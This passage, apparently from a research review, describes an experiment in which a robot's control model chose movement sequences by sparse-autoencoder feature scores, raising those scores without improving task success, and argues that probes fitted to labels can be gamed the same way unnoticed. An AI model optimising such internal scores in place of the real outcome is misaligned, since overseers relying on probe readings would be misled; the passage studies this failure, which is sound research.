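*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot experiment in which raising a reward based on internal features, which nobody had fitted to labels, did not improve performance. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features of the robot's control model that were associated with success. At each stage of a task, the system generated several possible sequences of movements and carried out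 the one with the highest feature score. The chosen sequences scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed only one of four simulated tasks, the same number as when it chose sequences at random or by random features. The control model running normally completed all four, and the researchers' own version of its sampling procedure completed three.

With only four tasks, this experiment can't show that the feature scores did harm. If selection by feature score made no difference, a gap at least as large as one success against three would still occur about a quarter of the time. The experiment also involved no training and no probe fitted to trusted labels. But it does separate association from causation. A feature can be associated with success across ordinary attempts without causing it, and selecting for that feature then raises the score without changing the outcome. A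 fitted probe could fail in the same way, and its scores would not reveal the problem. In the studies of false claims and rubrics, the evidence that the models had improved came from graders that did not use the probes: Gemini with web search, GPT-4o, and people who compared answers.
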